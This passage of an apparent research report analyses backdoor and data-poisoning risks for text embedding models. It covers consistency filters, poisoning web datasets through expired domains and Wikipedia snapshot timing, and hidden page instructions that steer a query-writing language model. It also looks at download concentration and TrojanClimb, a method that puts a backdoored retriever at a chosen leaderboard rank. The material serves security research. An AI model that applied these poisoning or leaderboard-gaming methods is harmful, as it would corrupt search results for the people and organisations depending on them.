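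Teams also reuse each other's data. *Nomic Embed* (2024) came with its training pairs, and *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* describes models trained on 172.8 million pairs from Nomic. A poisoned pair in a popular dataset could reach several models from different publishers, although releasing the pairs also lets outsiders inspect them.

### What the consistency filter would catch

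The main filter for CCPairs ranks each pair's passage against a million random ones by similarity to the query, and keeps the pair only if its passage comes first or second. About one pair in five passes. The ranking model is trained on all 1.3 billion raw pairs. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn the regular patterns in noisy data before they memorize the exceptions, so a mismatched pair usually ranks poorly even when the model has trained on it. Filtering also improves the final model, E5, which averaged 51.6 on six retrieval tests when trained on the filtered pairs, compared with 50.0 when trained on all the raw pairs.

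To make every question containing a trigger retrieve the article on Pavia Cathedral, as in the search-agent experiment, an attacker could post pairs that match such questions with the article. A model that hasn't learned the trigger would score the article as no more relevant to a question about helicopters than a random text. The article would then have roughly a two-in-a-million chance of ranking first or second, so the filter would remove nearly all of these pairs.

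But the filter model has trained on the attacker's pairs too. If there are enough of them for it to learn the trigger, it will rank the cathedral article near the top and keep the pairs. The filter would therefore remove the attacker's unrelated pairs only when there are too few to teach a model the trigger.

If an attacker reuses one target passage, its copies compete with each other in the ranking. When 5,000 pairs share the passage and the million random passages come from the raw data, about four of the million will be copies, so a pair's own copy could easily miss the top two. An attacker who only wants to hide documents can avoid this by using a different passage each time.

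Some later teams, including Nomic, filter with a model that somebody else has already trained. *MOSAIC* (2025), a method for adapting embedding models to a specialist field, used gte-base. A filter model that wasn't trained on the attacker's pairs can't have learned the trigger from them. It could still have a backdoor of its own, since it may also be a public download.

Filters of this type would not stop a misleading pair on the right topic, because they measure only how well the title and text match. An attacker could publish pages that contain outdated, unsafe guides, under titles that combine the trigger with a question about how to configure a program safely.

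| Poisoned pair | Filter model trained on the same raw pairs | Filter model trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with an unrelated passage, few pairs | removes it | removes it |
| Trigger with an unrelated passage, many pairs | probably keeps it | removes it |
| Trigger with a misleading passage on the same topic | keeps it | keeps it |
| Good match with the trigger in both texts | keeps it | keeps it |

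These are predictions from how the filters work. None of the papers that describe the filters reports a test on deliberately poisoned pairs.

### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to do so.

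One method is to buy expired domains. Many large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The team calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million captioned images, that is roughly 41,000 images. The team bought a few domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

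The other way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into an official snapshot, which is where datasets usually get Wikipedia's text. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process goes through the articles in a predictable order, and the team could mostly predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. Editors would probably undo a malicious edit, but the snapshot would keep it if they did so after the article was copied. About 32% of reversions take more than an hour, which would usually be late enough.

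From these figures, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They didn't edit any articles to test this, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, which reveals any change to it, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem with the snapshots, but the paper doesn't report a fix. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper have no hashes.

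Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two of the datasets through expired domains, and found none.

The domain attack doesn't transfer directly to CCPairs. Wang and colleagues took their web pages from a 2022 Common Crawl snapshot, which stores the text itself, so an attacker would have had to control a page before the crawler visited it. An expired domain might still help an attacker, because the crawler may already have its address. Likewise, the Wikipedia text came from a version that another team had released, so only an edit included in that version could have reached E5.

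Text pairs are easier to poison than image-caption pairs in other ways. The buyer of an expired domain can change an image but not its caption, whereas the owner of a web page controls both texts in a pair. Hashes don't help if the page was already malicious when the crawler first fetched it. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare pages with, and no curator who could spot malicious edits.

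### How many poisoned pairs an attacker might need

The most relevant numbers come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on three million captioned pictures. They added a small patch to 300 of the pictures (0.01%) and gave those pictures captions describing the attacker's chosen category. The models then assigned that category to other pictures with the patch about half the time. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs.

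They also held the number of poisoned pairs fixed and changed the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, though the share still seems to matter when the number is small.

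Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset larger than CCPairs, and trained a CLIP model on that copy. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. Poisoning the same share of CCPairs would take about 660 pairs. However, this attack affected one chosen picture and had no trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model barely changed as models and their training data grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed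 with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

In CCPairs, 250 pairs would be about one in 1.1 million. At 2.4 passes over the data, E5's training would use them about 600 times, or once every 33 steps. The total may be closer to 800 for pairs from the open web, because the team gave scientific papers a sampling weight of 0.3. If that means training drew pairs from papers at 30% of the normal rate, it used each of the other pairs about 3.2 times. With the single pass described in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, training would use each of the 250 pairs only once.

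That is at least as many exposures as the language models had, if they saw each document once. But 250 pairs might not be enough, for several reasons.

A language model gets more training from each poisoned document than an embedding model gets from each poisoned text pair. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 documents gave the language model about 420,000 tokens to predict. E5 cut every text at 128 tokens when training on web-mined pairs, so 250 pairs hold at most 64,000 tokens, and the loss scores each pair only on whether the query picks out its passage.

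Making a model write gibberish is also an easy goal, because any nonsense will do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to make language models output an attacker's payload when asked for shell commands. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, over 600 times the rate Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. In tests with a rare string at a random position, one form of the attack had an average success rate between 0.8% and 16.4%, depending on the model's size and stage of training. For search, pushing the right documents off the shortlist is probably closer to the gibberish task, and making one document outrank millions of others is probably harder.

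The contrastive loss also gives the attacker less control. Carlini and Terzis point out that training can bring a poisoned picture and its caption together by moving either one's vector. They used many different captions so that moving the picture's vector was simpler than moving all the captions' vectors. Someone poisoning text pairs could match many different triggered questions with one document for the same reason, but would then face the problem of competing copies in the filter.

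The filter could considerably raise the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs. If the attacker's pairs passed at the average rate of one in five, the raw data would have to contain about 1,200 for 250 to survive. Later training on labelled pairs might also weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues saw when they continued training a poisoned language model on clean text.

The CLIP experiments suggest that an attacker would need more poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, so their model saw the 300 poisoned pairs 9,000 times. An attacker would need about 3,700 pairs to get that many exposures in E5's training, and 27,000 to match the 0.01% share of the training data that was poisoned in the CLIP experiments. One automatically generated website could hold even 27,000 pages, though the crawler might not collect them all.

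### Tests on text retrieval

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the full-scale contrastive pretraining of a text embedding model. The two closest experiments used smaller training sets and gave the attacker much more control over them.

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BadCode, an older attack that VenomRACG was compared against. BadCode poisons pairs of comments and code, which are similar to the pairs of titles and passages in CCPairs. Like VenomRACG, it ties a common word such as "file" to a name in the code, but it only adds a short token to an existing name. The attacker can alter training data but doesn't control the training or need to know which model the victim uses.

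BadCode's effect on rankings was small for a search attack. The test code started halfway down the results. Randomly chosen tokens raised it to an average of 45% of the way down, and tokens chosen to suit the word "file" raised it to an average of 21%. In a collection of a million items, 21% would be about position 210,000, far below anything a user would see.

Long and colleagues' experiment on grammar errors is the closest direct test, because it used questions and passages and measured what reached the top of the results. Their attacker needs no access to the model or its training settings, but has to alter a fifth of the training pairs and plant passages in the victim's collection.

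A fifth of CCPairs would be 54 million pairs, almost as many as all its Reddit pairs. Even 5%, the lowest share that Long and colleagues tried, would be 13.5 million pairs. An attacker couldn't realistically post that many on the open web. Someone who prepares a small labelled dataset for a company could alter a fifth of it much more easily.

The poisoned pairs would probably pass a consistency filter, because each question kept its correct passage. The attack's success depended heavily on which kind of grammatical error served as the trigger. When the triggers were all wrong verb forms, one of the attacker's passages appeared in the top five results for 20.4% of questions, compared with 2.2% for wrong prepositions.

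A backdoor triggered by grammar errors may require poisoning an especially large share of the data, because web text is full of such errors. One of the Stack Exchange questions in CCPairs is "Will killing Python made problems for Apache", and its answer is well written. Pairs like this one train the model to match questions containing errors with text that has none, which weakens the backdoor. If the trigger is instead a rare string that the attacker invented, the attacker might write every pair that contains it, so no other pairs would weaken the backdoor in this way.

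Because Nomic's pairs are public, researchers could run the missing experiment. They could add 250, 2,500 and 25,000 poisoned pairs to separate copies of the raw data, apply the filter, train a model on each copy, and measure what triggered queries retrieve. Each run would cost about as much as training the mid-sized E5, an amount many university groups could afford.

### Pairs written by language models

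Developers increasingly have language models write part of the training data. Google, for example, used its Gemini language model to generate training examples for Gemini Embedding and to remove poor ones. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) calls such synthetic data the core driving force in training embedding models. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes using synthetic data to adapt existing models to new search tasks.

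To make the synthetic pairs for Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues had a retrieval model pick five types of person who might search for each document. The language model Qwen3-32B then chose one of the five and wrote a query from that person's point of view, following instructions about the query's type, length, difficulty and language.

Qwen3-32B writes the query in each pair, so an attacker can supply only the document. Someone who posts a web page may get it into the corpus that the documents come from, but they can no longer simply put a trigger into a question and match it with an unrelated document. A page about an invented product would lead to queries that name the product, but a search system should return that page for those queries.

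The attacker might still influence the query indirectly. A page could contain hidden instructions for the language model to put a certain phrase in every query it writes. The language model could also have a backdoor that makes it write queries that suit the attacker whenever the trigger appears in its input. The backdoor could perhaps come from a few hundred poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested either attack on a system that generates training pairs.

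For the second round of training, Zhang and colleagues kept only synthetic pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which should remove most queries unrelated to their document. A misleading document would still pass if its query matched it. Nomic also tried a similarity threshold on its mined pairs, but went back to ranking because the threshold removed good pairs and lowered retrieval scores.

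Some embedding models, including IBM's Granite models, still train on mined pairs as well as synthetic queries. Granite's synthetic queries were for paragraphs from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

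## Download records: how many systems share the same few models

No register lists which embedding model each search system runs. The closest public evidence is Hugging Face's count of each model's downloads over the previous 30 days.

The small English embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the Sentence Transformers project released in 2021, is far ahead of the rest in downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives its count on 9 July 2026 as 255.4 million. That was the highest count for any kind of model on the hub.

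The table shows monthly downloads in millions. The earlier counts come from AI Tools' lists *sentence similarity models* and *feature extraction models*, which date from early May 2026 or before. The later counts come from Hugging Face pages, including a May listing and a user's *Embedding* collection, and from the software company Mixpeek's catalogue of hub models and its page on all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

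| Model | Early May 2026 or before | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 240.0 | 251.0 (September) |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 44.9 | 48 (May) |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 36.5 | – |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 34.4 | 49.1 (late May) |
| bge-m3 | 21.0 | 35.2 (July) |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 15.3 | 14.8 (July) |
| multilingual-e5-large | 7.2 | 7.2 (late May) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5.8 | 10.8 (July) |
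| gte-multilingual-base | 2.5 | – |

### Measuring the concentration

Publishers tag most embedding models as either "sentence similarity" or "feature extraction". The AI Tools lists of the most downloaded models under each tag have 139 entries in total. Six process audio and one is a reranker. The other 132 together had 563.8 million downloads in a month. A few of those are base encoders or have unclear names, but they have too few downloads to change the results much.

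Let $d_i$ be the downloads of model $i$, with the models in order from most to least downloaded. Then

$$s_i=\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},\qquad C_k=s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_k,\qquad H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Model $i$ has a share $s_i$ of all downloads, and the top-k share, $C_k$, is the combined share of the $k$ most popular models. $H$, the sum of squared shares, is the probability that two downloads picked at random are of the same model. If $N$ models had equal shares, $H$ would be $1/N$, so $1/H$ is the number of equally popular models that would produce the same $H$.

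| Measure | All 132 entries | Without all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top model's share | 42.6% | 13.9% |
| Top 3 | 57.0% | 35.7% |
| Top 5 | 66.8% | 47.0% |
| Top 10 | 76.2% | 60.9% |
| H | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| 1/H | 5.0 | 17.8 |

Downloads of embedding models are as concentrated as if five models shared them equally, mostly because of one model. Across the whole hub, the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Three embedding models together account for a larger share than that of all embedding model downloads.

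The other well-known families have far fewer downloads. The BGE models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) account for 15.0% of the total, all-mpnet-base-v2 for 6.5%, Microsoft's E5 models for 4.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding and GTE models for 1.7% and 1.3%. These figures exclude copies that other people have published.

The lists leave out models with fewer than about 287,000 downloads, so they overstate the leaders' shares. Friedman's sample of the hub's top 3,000 models includes models with as few as about 71,000. In that sample, models under the two tags had about 683 million of the 2.81 billion downloads (24.3%), and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 37% of that 683 million. Including the remaining small models would lower its share further, though probably not by enough to change the overall pattern.

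The top three models also come from the same Hugging Face account, Sentence Transformers. Anyone who took over that account could replace the files of all three. Counting them as one source raises $H$ to 0.33, equivalent to three equal sources.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

Dai and colleagues, who developed the DisarmRAG attack, support their scenario by stating that text encoders account for over 45% of total model downloads on Hugging Face. They present this figure as a result of their own analysis, but they cite *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article that Loïck Bourdois published on Hugging Face in 2025.

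On 1 October 2025, Bourdois collected all-time download counts for the 50 most downloaded companies, groups and individuals. They accounted for 36.5 billion of the hub's 45.4 billion downloads, or 80.2%. Base encoders such as BERT made up 22.3% of the top 50's downloads, and models fine-tuned from such encoders made up another 22.7%, for a total of 45%.

The figure therefore covers only the top 50 publishers. The share for the whole hub would be about 36% if none of the remaining downloads were of text encoders, and about 56% if all of them were.

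The figure also covers much more than retrievers. Half of it is base encoders, which people mostly download to build something else. The other half includes models that sort reviews by sentiment or find names in a text, although Bourdois writes that sentence similarity is the largest group. The 24.3% from Friedman's sample is a better estimate for embedding models, though even that includes some audio models. Embedding models are still a large part of what people download from the hub, so Dai and colleagues' argument still holds with the smaller number.

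### Defaults and habit

The most downloaded embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model from 2021 that leads by a wide margin even though newer models do better on tests. One reason is that many developers never deliberately choose a model. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* page points readers to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, the third most downloaded.

Default software settings also lead many systems to use the same few models. In 2025, the vector database Chroma used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 if a developer named no model. The Hugging Face component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, loaded all-mpnet-base-v2 by default. LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit, used a paid OpenAI model by default, so developers who kept that setting used no hub model. Chroma fetched its model from its own storage, so the hub's count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 doesn't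 include those users.

Example code can also act as a default, because people copy it. The sample in LangChain's *bge huggingface* guide loads bge-small-en, which still had about 422,000 downloads in a month although BAAI has replaced it with version 1.5. LangChain's *sentence transformers* guide instead tells developers to start from MTEB, a public ranking of embedding models. Hosting services narrow the choice further. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog*, which lists models that customers can run on its servers, has 20 embedding entries, including the three most downloaded models.

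Changing models later is a lot of work because vectors from different models can't be compared, so a team that switches has to compute new vectors for its entire collection. This probably helps explain why, as theCUBE Research describes, downloads gather around older, stable models that companies have already built into their systems. Only one of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 was also among the 25 most liked. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) adds that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by downloads.

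Because many systems share the same few models, a new backdoored model would have to displace one that people load out of habit, and very few new models do so. Tampering with an established model would reach far more systems, but the attacker would need access to its publisher's account.

Many programs load a model by name and get whatever version is current. The hub page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 changed as recently as June 2026, though such changes may affect only the documentation. If an attacker changed a model as little as DisarmRAG did, the tampered version could still work with vectors a company had already stored, and search would seem normal.

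### Different models with the same ancestor

Two organizations that use different embedding models, even ones from different publishers, may still depend on the same base encoder. The AI Tools lists describe BAAI's bge-m3 and Microsoft's multilingual-e5-base and multilingual-e5-large as built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Meta. These three models account for 5.7% of the downloads in the lists. Three models built on Microsoft's MPNet encoder, including all-mpnet-base-v2, account for another 7.3%.

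Grouping these models by ancestor raises $H$ only from 0.200 to about 0.203. Shared ancestry matters more for an organization that runs two retrievers to spread its risk. If it picked bge-m3 and multilingual-e5-large, a backdoor in XLM-RoBERTa could affect both.

The hub's labels are not enough to establish such a link. The tag "xlm-roberta" on the page for bge-m3 describes the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), and anyone can train new weights for it. Nomic's embedding models, for instance, have a BERT-type design, but Nomic trained its own encoder.

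If an attacker planted a backdoor in XLM-RoBERTa's files today, it couldn't reach existing copies of bge-m3, because BAAI trained that model from earlier files. It could reach only models that people train from now on, and only if it survived their contrastive training. There may be many such models, since Hugging Face showed 95.3 million monthly downloads for the standard version of BERT in July 2026.

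### How much do derivative models matter?

An attacker could also publish a backdoored derivative of a popular model, such as a version for a particular language or a quantized version, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Dai and colleagues argue that developers often adopt such derivatives. They count over 355 fine-tuned and 67 quantized versions of bge-m3, and at least 161 third-party variants of multilingual-e5-large. A Korean version of bge-m3 had more than 85,000 downloads, and a converted version from the account Xenova had more than 12,000.

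Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report figures in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that seem to suggest the opposite. They counted 233 derivatives among the 13,839 feature-extraction models on the hub in May 2025. These derivatives had 1.24 million of the category's 40.8 million monthly downloads, or about 3%. Nearly all of those downloads were of quantized versions, and fine-tuned ones had 0.3%.

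The two counts cover mostly different models. Bge-m3, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 all carry the sentence-similarity tag, but Suri and colleagues' table has no row for that tag. Bge-m3 alone has 422 versions, more than the 233 derivatives in their entire category. In the 2026 data, feature extraction accounts for only 22% to 28% of the downloads under the two tags, and it includes audio models.

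A derivative can also have a different tag from its original. Mixpeek's catalogue lists Xenova's converted copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 under feature extraction and the original under sentence similarity.

The 3% is probably too low, because publishers don't always declare which model theirs derives from. The hub identifies derivatives mainly from what publishers enter on their models' pages, and Bourdois found that the resulting family trees are often incomplete, especially for older models. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, apparently a re-upload, lists as its base the encoder that the original was trained from, rather than the embedding model it copies. In May 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced a filter that hides all fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. A copy with no declared ancestor would presumably stay visible as an original.

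The 2026 feature-extraction list shows roughly how large the error is. Five of its entries have the same name as a better-known model and far fewer likes, so they are almost certainly copies. These five alone had 7.6 million downloads, or 6.0% of the category, which is twice the share that Suri and colleagues found for all derivatives a year earlier. The copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 accounted for 3.3 million of those downloads.

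Under the sentence-similarity tag, however, entries recognizable by name as versions of a leading model had only about 0.6% of the downloads, and about 1.8% for the two tags together. These figures exclude derivatives with unrelated names and everything below the cut-off of 287,000 downloads, where most versions of bge-m3 must be. But even if all 422 versions of bge-m3 had 12,000 downloads a month, like Xenova's, they would total about 5 million, a seventh of bge-m3's own downloads in July.

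There are many derivatives, but most people download the originals. An attacker may still find it easier to introduce a backdoor through a derivative. A version of bge-m3 for Korean, for example, has few competitors, and its users already expect it to come from someone other than BAAI and to behave a little differently from the original.

The answer also depends on what counts as a derivative. If any model trained from a base encoder counts, then all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and nearly every other embedding model in these lists are derivatives.

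### Why downloads are not organizations

Friedman explains that Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file. The count includes HEAD requests, which only ask for information about a file, for example to find out whether it has changed. A program that already has the model on disk may therefore add to the count each time it starts and checks for a new version, so 255 million downloads does not mean 255 million users, or even 255 million copies of the model.

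Automated systems can produce counts this large by downloading the same files repeatedly. The July count averages about 98 requests per second. Software teams often run their tests on a fresh virtual machine, which has to download everything again. A team that did this 1,000 times a day would add 30,000 downloads a month, and about 8,500 such teams would account for the whole July count. The AI Wire also mentions coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, as a growing source of traffic.

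The downloads of some models in the lists seem to come from just one or two machines. A model called "repeat" had 1.24 million downloads, and "vram-16" and "lambda" had several hundred thousand each, but none of the three had any likes.

Download counts can change faster than the number of users plausibly could. Hugging Face's *Models* collection showed 3.74 million downloads for nomic-embed-text-v1.5 in March 2026 and 15.3 million by early May. The count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rose from 155 million to 260 million over about the same period. Hugging Face's *BGE* page listed 22.6 million downloads for bge-small-en-v1.5 in the spring, less than half its count in late May. Thousands of companies are unlikely to have adopted these models within a few weeks. A change in some large automated system is a better explanation, so small differences in rank between models mean very little.

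Other ways of counting give very different totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Bourdois's total for the hub is about 20 times as large. Bourdois attributes this partly to the paper counting only downloads in the first year after a model's release. That rule would exclude all downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 since 2022. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who use the same data, point out that repeated downloads inflate the totals and that the rankings change when each user counts once.

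The hub's counts also miss many users. xberg's *Embedding Models* contains unmodified copies of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and several BGE and E5 models, which its developer keeps for its own product. KimtOS's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* is a copy of Xenova's copy. The company delivers it to users from its own servers, so the hub's count of 64 downloads doesn't show how many people use the product. The hub doesn't track downloads at all for MobileTransformers' *all MiniLM L6 v2*, another converted version.

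Download records miss even more of the use that happens through commercial services, because a provider needs to download a checkpoint only once to serve thousands of customers. Lucidworks, which sells search software, offers models from the E5, GTE, BGE and Arctic families, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, includes gte-base. If a provider's checkpoint had a backdoor, every customer served by it would be exposed, and some might not know which model they were using.

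### Evidence from code and surveys

Records of software packages come a little closer to counting projects. In May 2026, the open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms listed 5,182 public code repositories and 710 other packages that depended on the Sentence Transformers library. The library had 25.8 million downloads in the previous month. The download count for the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was about ten times as high, which fits the idea that the hub mostly counts programs starting up. But installations of the library are also largely automated, and other libraries can load the model.

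The 5,182 repositories are a minimum count of the projects that use the library, because most company code is private. Many of them will be experiments or coursework, and the count doesn't show which model each one loads.

According to an industry report cited by Dai and colleagues, about 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open-source repositories on Hugging Face. Hugging Face says more than 30% of the 500 largest US companies had verified accounts there in March 2026. Neither figure shows how many of these companies run a downloaded embedding model, and no survey appears to have asked which one they use.

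A researcher could answer part of the question from public code. Developers usually write the model's name in the code that loads it, so the researcher could search the 5,182 repositories for those names, exclude abandoned projects and recalculate $C_k$ and $H$. Each project would then count once, however often its test machines download the model.

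## Embedding leaderboards as a route to adoption

New embedding models rarely displace the old defaults, so an attacker who publishes one needs a way to get it noticed. One way is a leaderboard, a public table of models ranked by test scores, which developers consult when they want something better than a default.

The main leaderboard for embedding models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which dates from 2022. Hugging Face's *MTEB* describes an early version with 56 datasets and eight types of task. By 2025, contributors had expanded it to more than 500 tasks and 250 languages, according to *MMTEB*.

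### How MTEB turns test results into a rank

A common score for search tasks is nDCG@10, which depends on where the right documents appear among the first ten results. If a query has only one right document and the model puts it at position $i$, the score is

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\quad\text{for } i\le 10,\qquad 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

For each query, the model scores 1 if it ranks the relevant document first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. A task's score is the average over all its queries, so a backdoor such as the one triggered by "author" would barely affect the task's score.

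MTEB's code for its newer search benchmark, RTEB, then combines the task results using a Borda count, in which a model earns points on each task according to how many other models it beats. The size of its lead over those models doesn't affect the points.

### Who runs the tests

For its first few years, the MTEB leaderboard took many of its scores from the models' own Hugging Face pages, where publishers could enter any score they liked. MTEB no longer accepts scores submitted this way.

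Anyone can still submit a model. MTEB's *Adding a Model* tells submitters to add a description of the model to MTEB's code, run the tests themselves with MTEB's software, and send the results to a public repository. The results appear on the leaderboard about a day after a maintainer accepts them. The model must be publicly available, and if it comes from a paper, the submitter should reproduce the paper's results on at least one benchmark.

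*Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua et al., 2025) calls the contents of the new repository "verified results". Maintainers and other users can question a suspicious score before it is published, and each result records the exact versions of the model, test data and software so that others can repeat the test. But neither document describes the maintainers routinely rerunning every model. Submitters still produce most scores themselves, though a false score is now much easier to expose.

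A rerun can fail to reproduce a model's reported score even if nobody cheated. Some models expect a short prefix such as "query:" before each text, and some use different instructions for different tasks. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until MTEB's software supported such prefixes.

The recorded version also matters for security because a publisher can earn a score with a clean model and later replace the weights. The score belongs to the old version, but a program that loads the model by name gets the new one.

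### Public test data and declared training data

MTEB's public datasets include the right answers, so a developer can train a model on the test itself. A milder and more common practice is to train on the part of a dataset set aside for training and then take the test that comes from the same source. Chung and colleagues measure this with a zero-shot score:

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

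Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number the model trained on. e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95%, so it trained on about one dataset in twenty. Chung and colleagues note that the highest-ranking models on the older English benchmark reached their rank by training on its tasks, and that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data.

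The leaderboard at first displayed only models that had a zero-shot score of 100% or hadn't disclosed their training data. Users complained that this punished honesty, because it hid a strong model if its publisher admitted to training on one of the leaderboard's datasets, but not if the publisher disclosed nothing. The maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed information about each model.

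The score still depends on what publishers declare. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), the score typically covers only the training portion of each dataset. An attacker who trains on the test questions can leave them out of the declaration. MTEB also has a procedure for reporting models trained on test data, but someone has to notice the problem first.

### RTEB's private tests

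In October 2025, the maintainers launched RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which covers search in fields such as law, finance, health care and programming. It started with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones. The maintainers run the private tests themselves and promised not to publish models trained on the private data. A model that does well on the public sets but much worse on the private ones has probably overfit to the public sets.

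The private sets are only partly secret, because Hugging Face describes where some of them came from. One uses TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial reports, and another uses legal texts from a Japanese government website. An attacker could train on those sources without seeing the private versions.

Octen, a team that develops embedding models, then complained that some competitors had access to the private test data and that some models owed most of their lead to it. Octen had an interest in the dispute, since its own largest model came second on the private tests and first on the public ones.

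In Octen's published scores, all 18 models with both public and private results did better on the private tests, by between 2 and 20 points out of 100, so the private tests seem to be easier. Octen's two largest models have the smallest gaps, which Octen presents as a sign that they generalize well, but a small gap could also mean that a model fits the public tests unusually closely. A large gap doesn't show that a model had special access to the private tests, since bge-m3, which is older than RTEB, has a gap of 15 points.

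MTEB responded by removing the private scores from RTEB's table and calculating the ranks from public tasks alone. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page calls the removal temporary. Developers can still ask for a private test, the only kind that the maintainers always run themselves, but the result no longer affects a model's rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private tests of language models, had warned that such tests can reduce contamination while creating new risks.

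### TrojanClimb: a poisoned model with a competitive score

Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, whose counts of derivative models appeared in the download records, also tested whether an attacker could get a poisoned model onto a leaderboard. Their method, TrojanClimb, combines three aims in one training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{c_p\,\ell_{\text{poison}}}_{\text{attack}}+\underbrace{c_u\,\ell_{\text{util}}}_{\text{general usefulness}}+\underbrace{c_b\,\ell_{\text{bench}}}_{\text{benchmark score}}$$

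The constants $c_p$, $c_u$ and $c_b$ set the weight of each aim. The attack term is the loss on the attacker's poisoned examples. To make the model generally useful, the attacker can include ordinary training data, or start from a good public model with weights $\theta_0$ and penalize the distance $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$.

The benchmark term exploits the public test data:

$$\ell_{\text{bench}}=\left|\lambda_r-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right|$$

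$D$ is the test data and $\lambda_r$ is the loss that would put the model at rank $r$. The attacker aims for a chosen rank because a nearly perfect score might prompt someone to investigate. For example, if the top three models have losses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a loss of 0.75 would put the attacker's model second.

Suri and colleagues gave their embedding models one of two harmful goals. The first is a backdoor triggered by a brand name. When a query mentions Amazon, the model should rank relevant documents higher if their tone is negative. Each poisoned example pairs such a query with a negative document and uses neutral and positive documents on the same subject as wrong answers. Without those wrong answers, the model might learn to return negative documents on any subject. Further examples pair queries about other brands, such as eBay, with their normal documents, so that the bias applies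 only to Amazon.

The other goal is to make the model prefer documents that contain a chosen web address, whatever the query. The trigger is in the document, so any user's search can set it off. Training pairs a query with a relevant document that has the address inserted. The wrong answers include copies of the same document, one without the address and one with a different address, which teaches the model to favour the chosen address rather than links in general.

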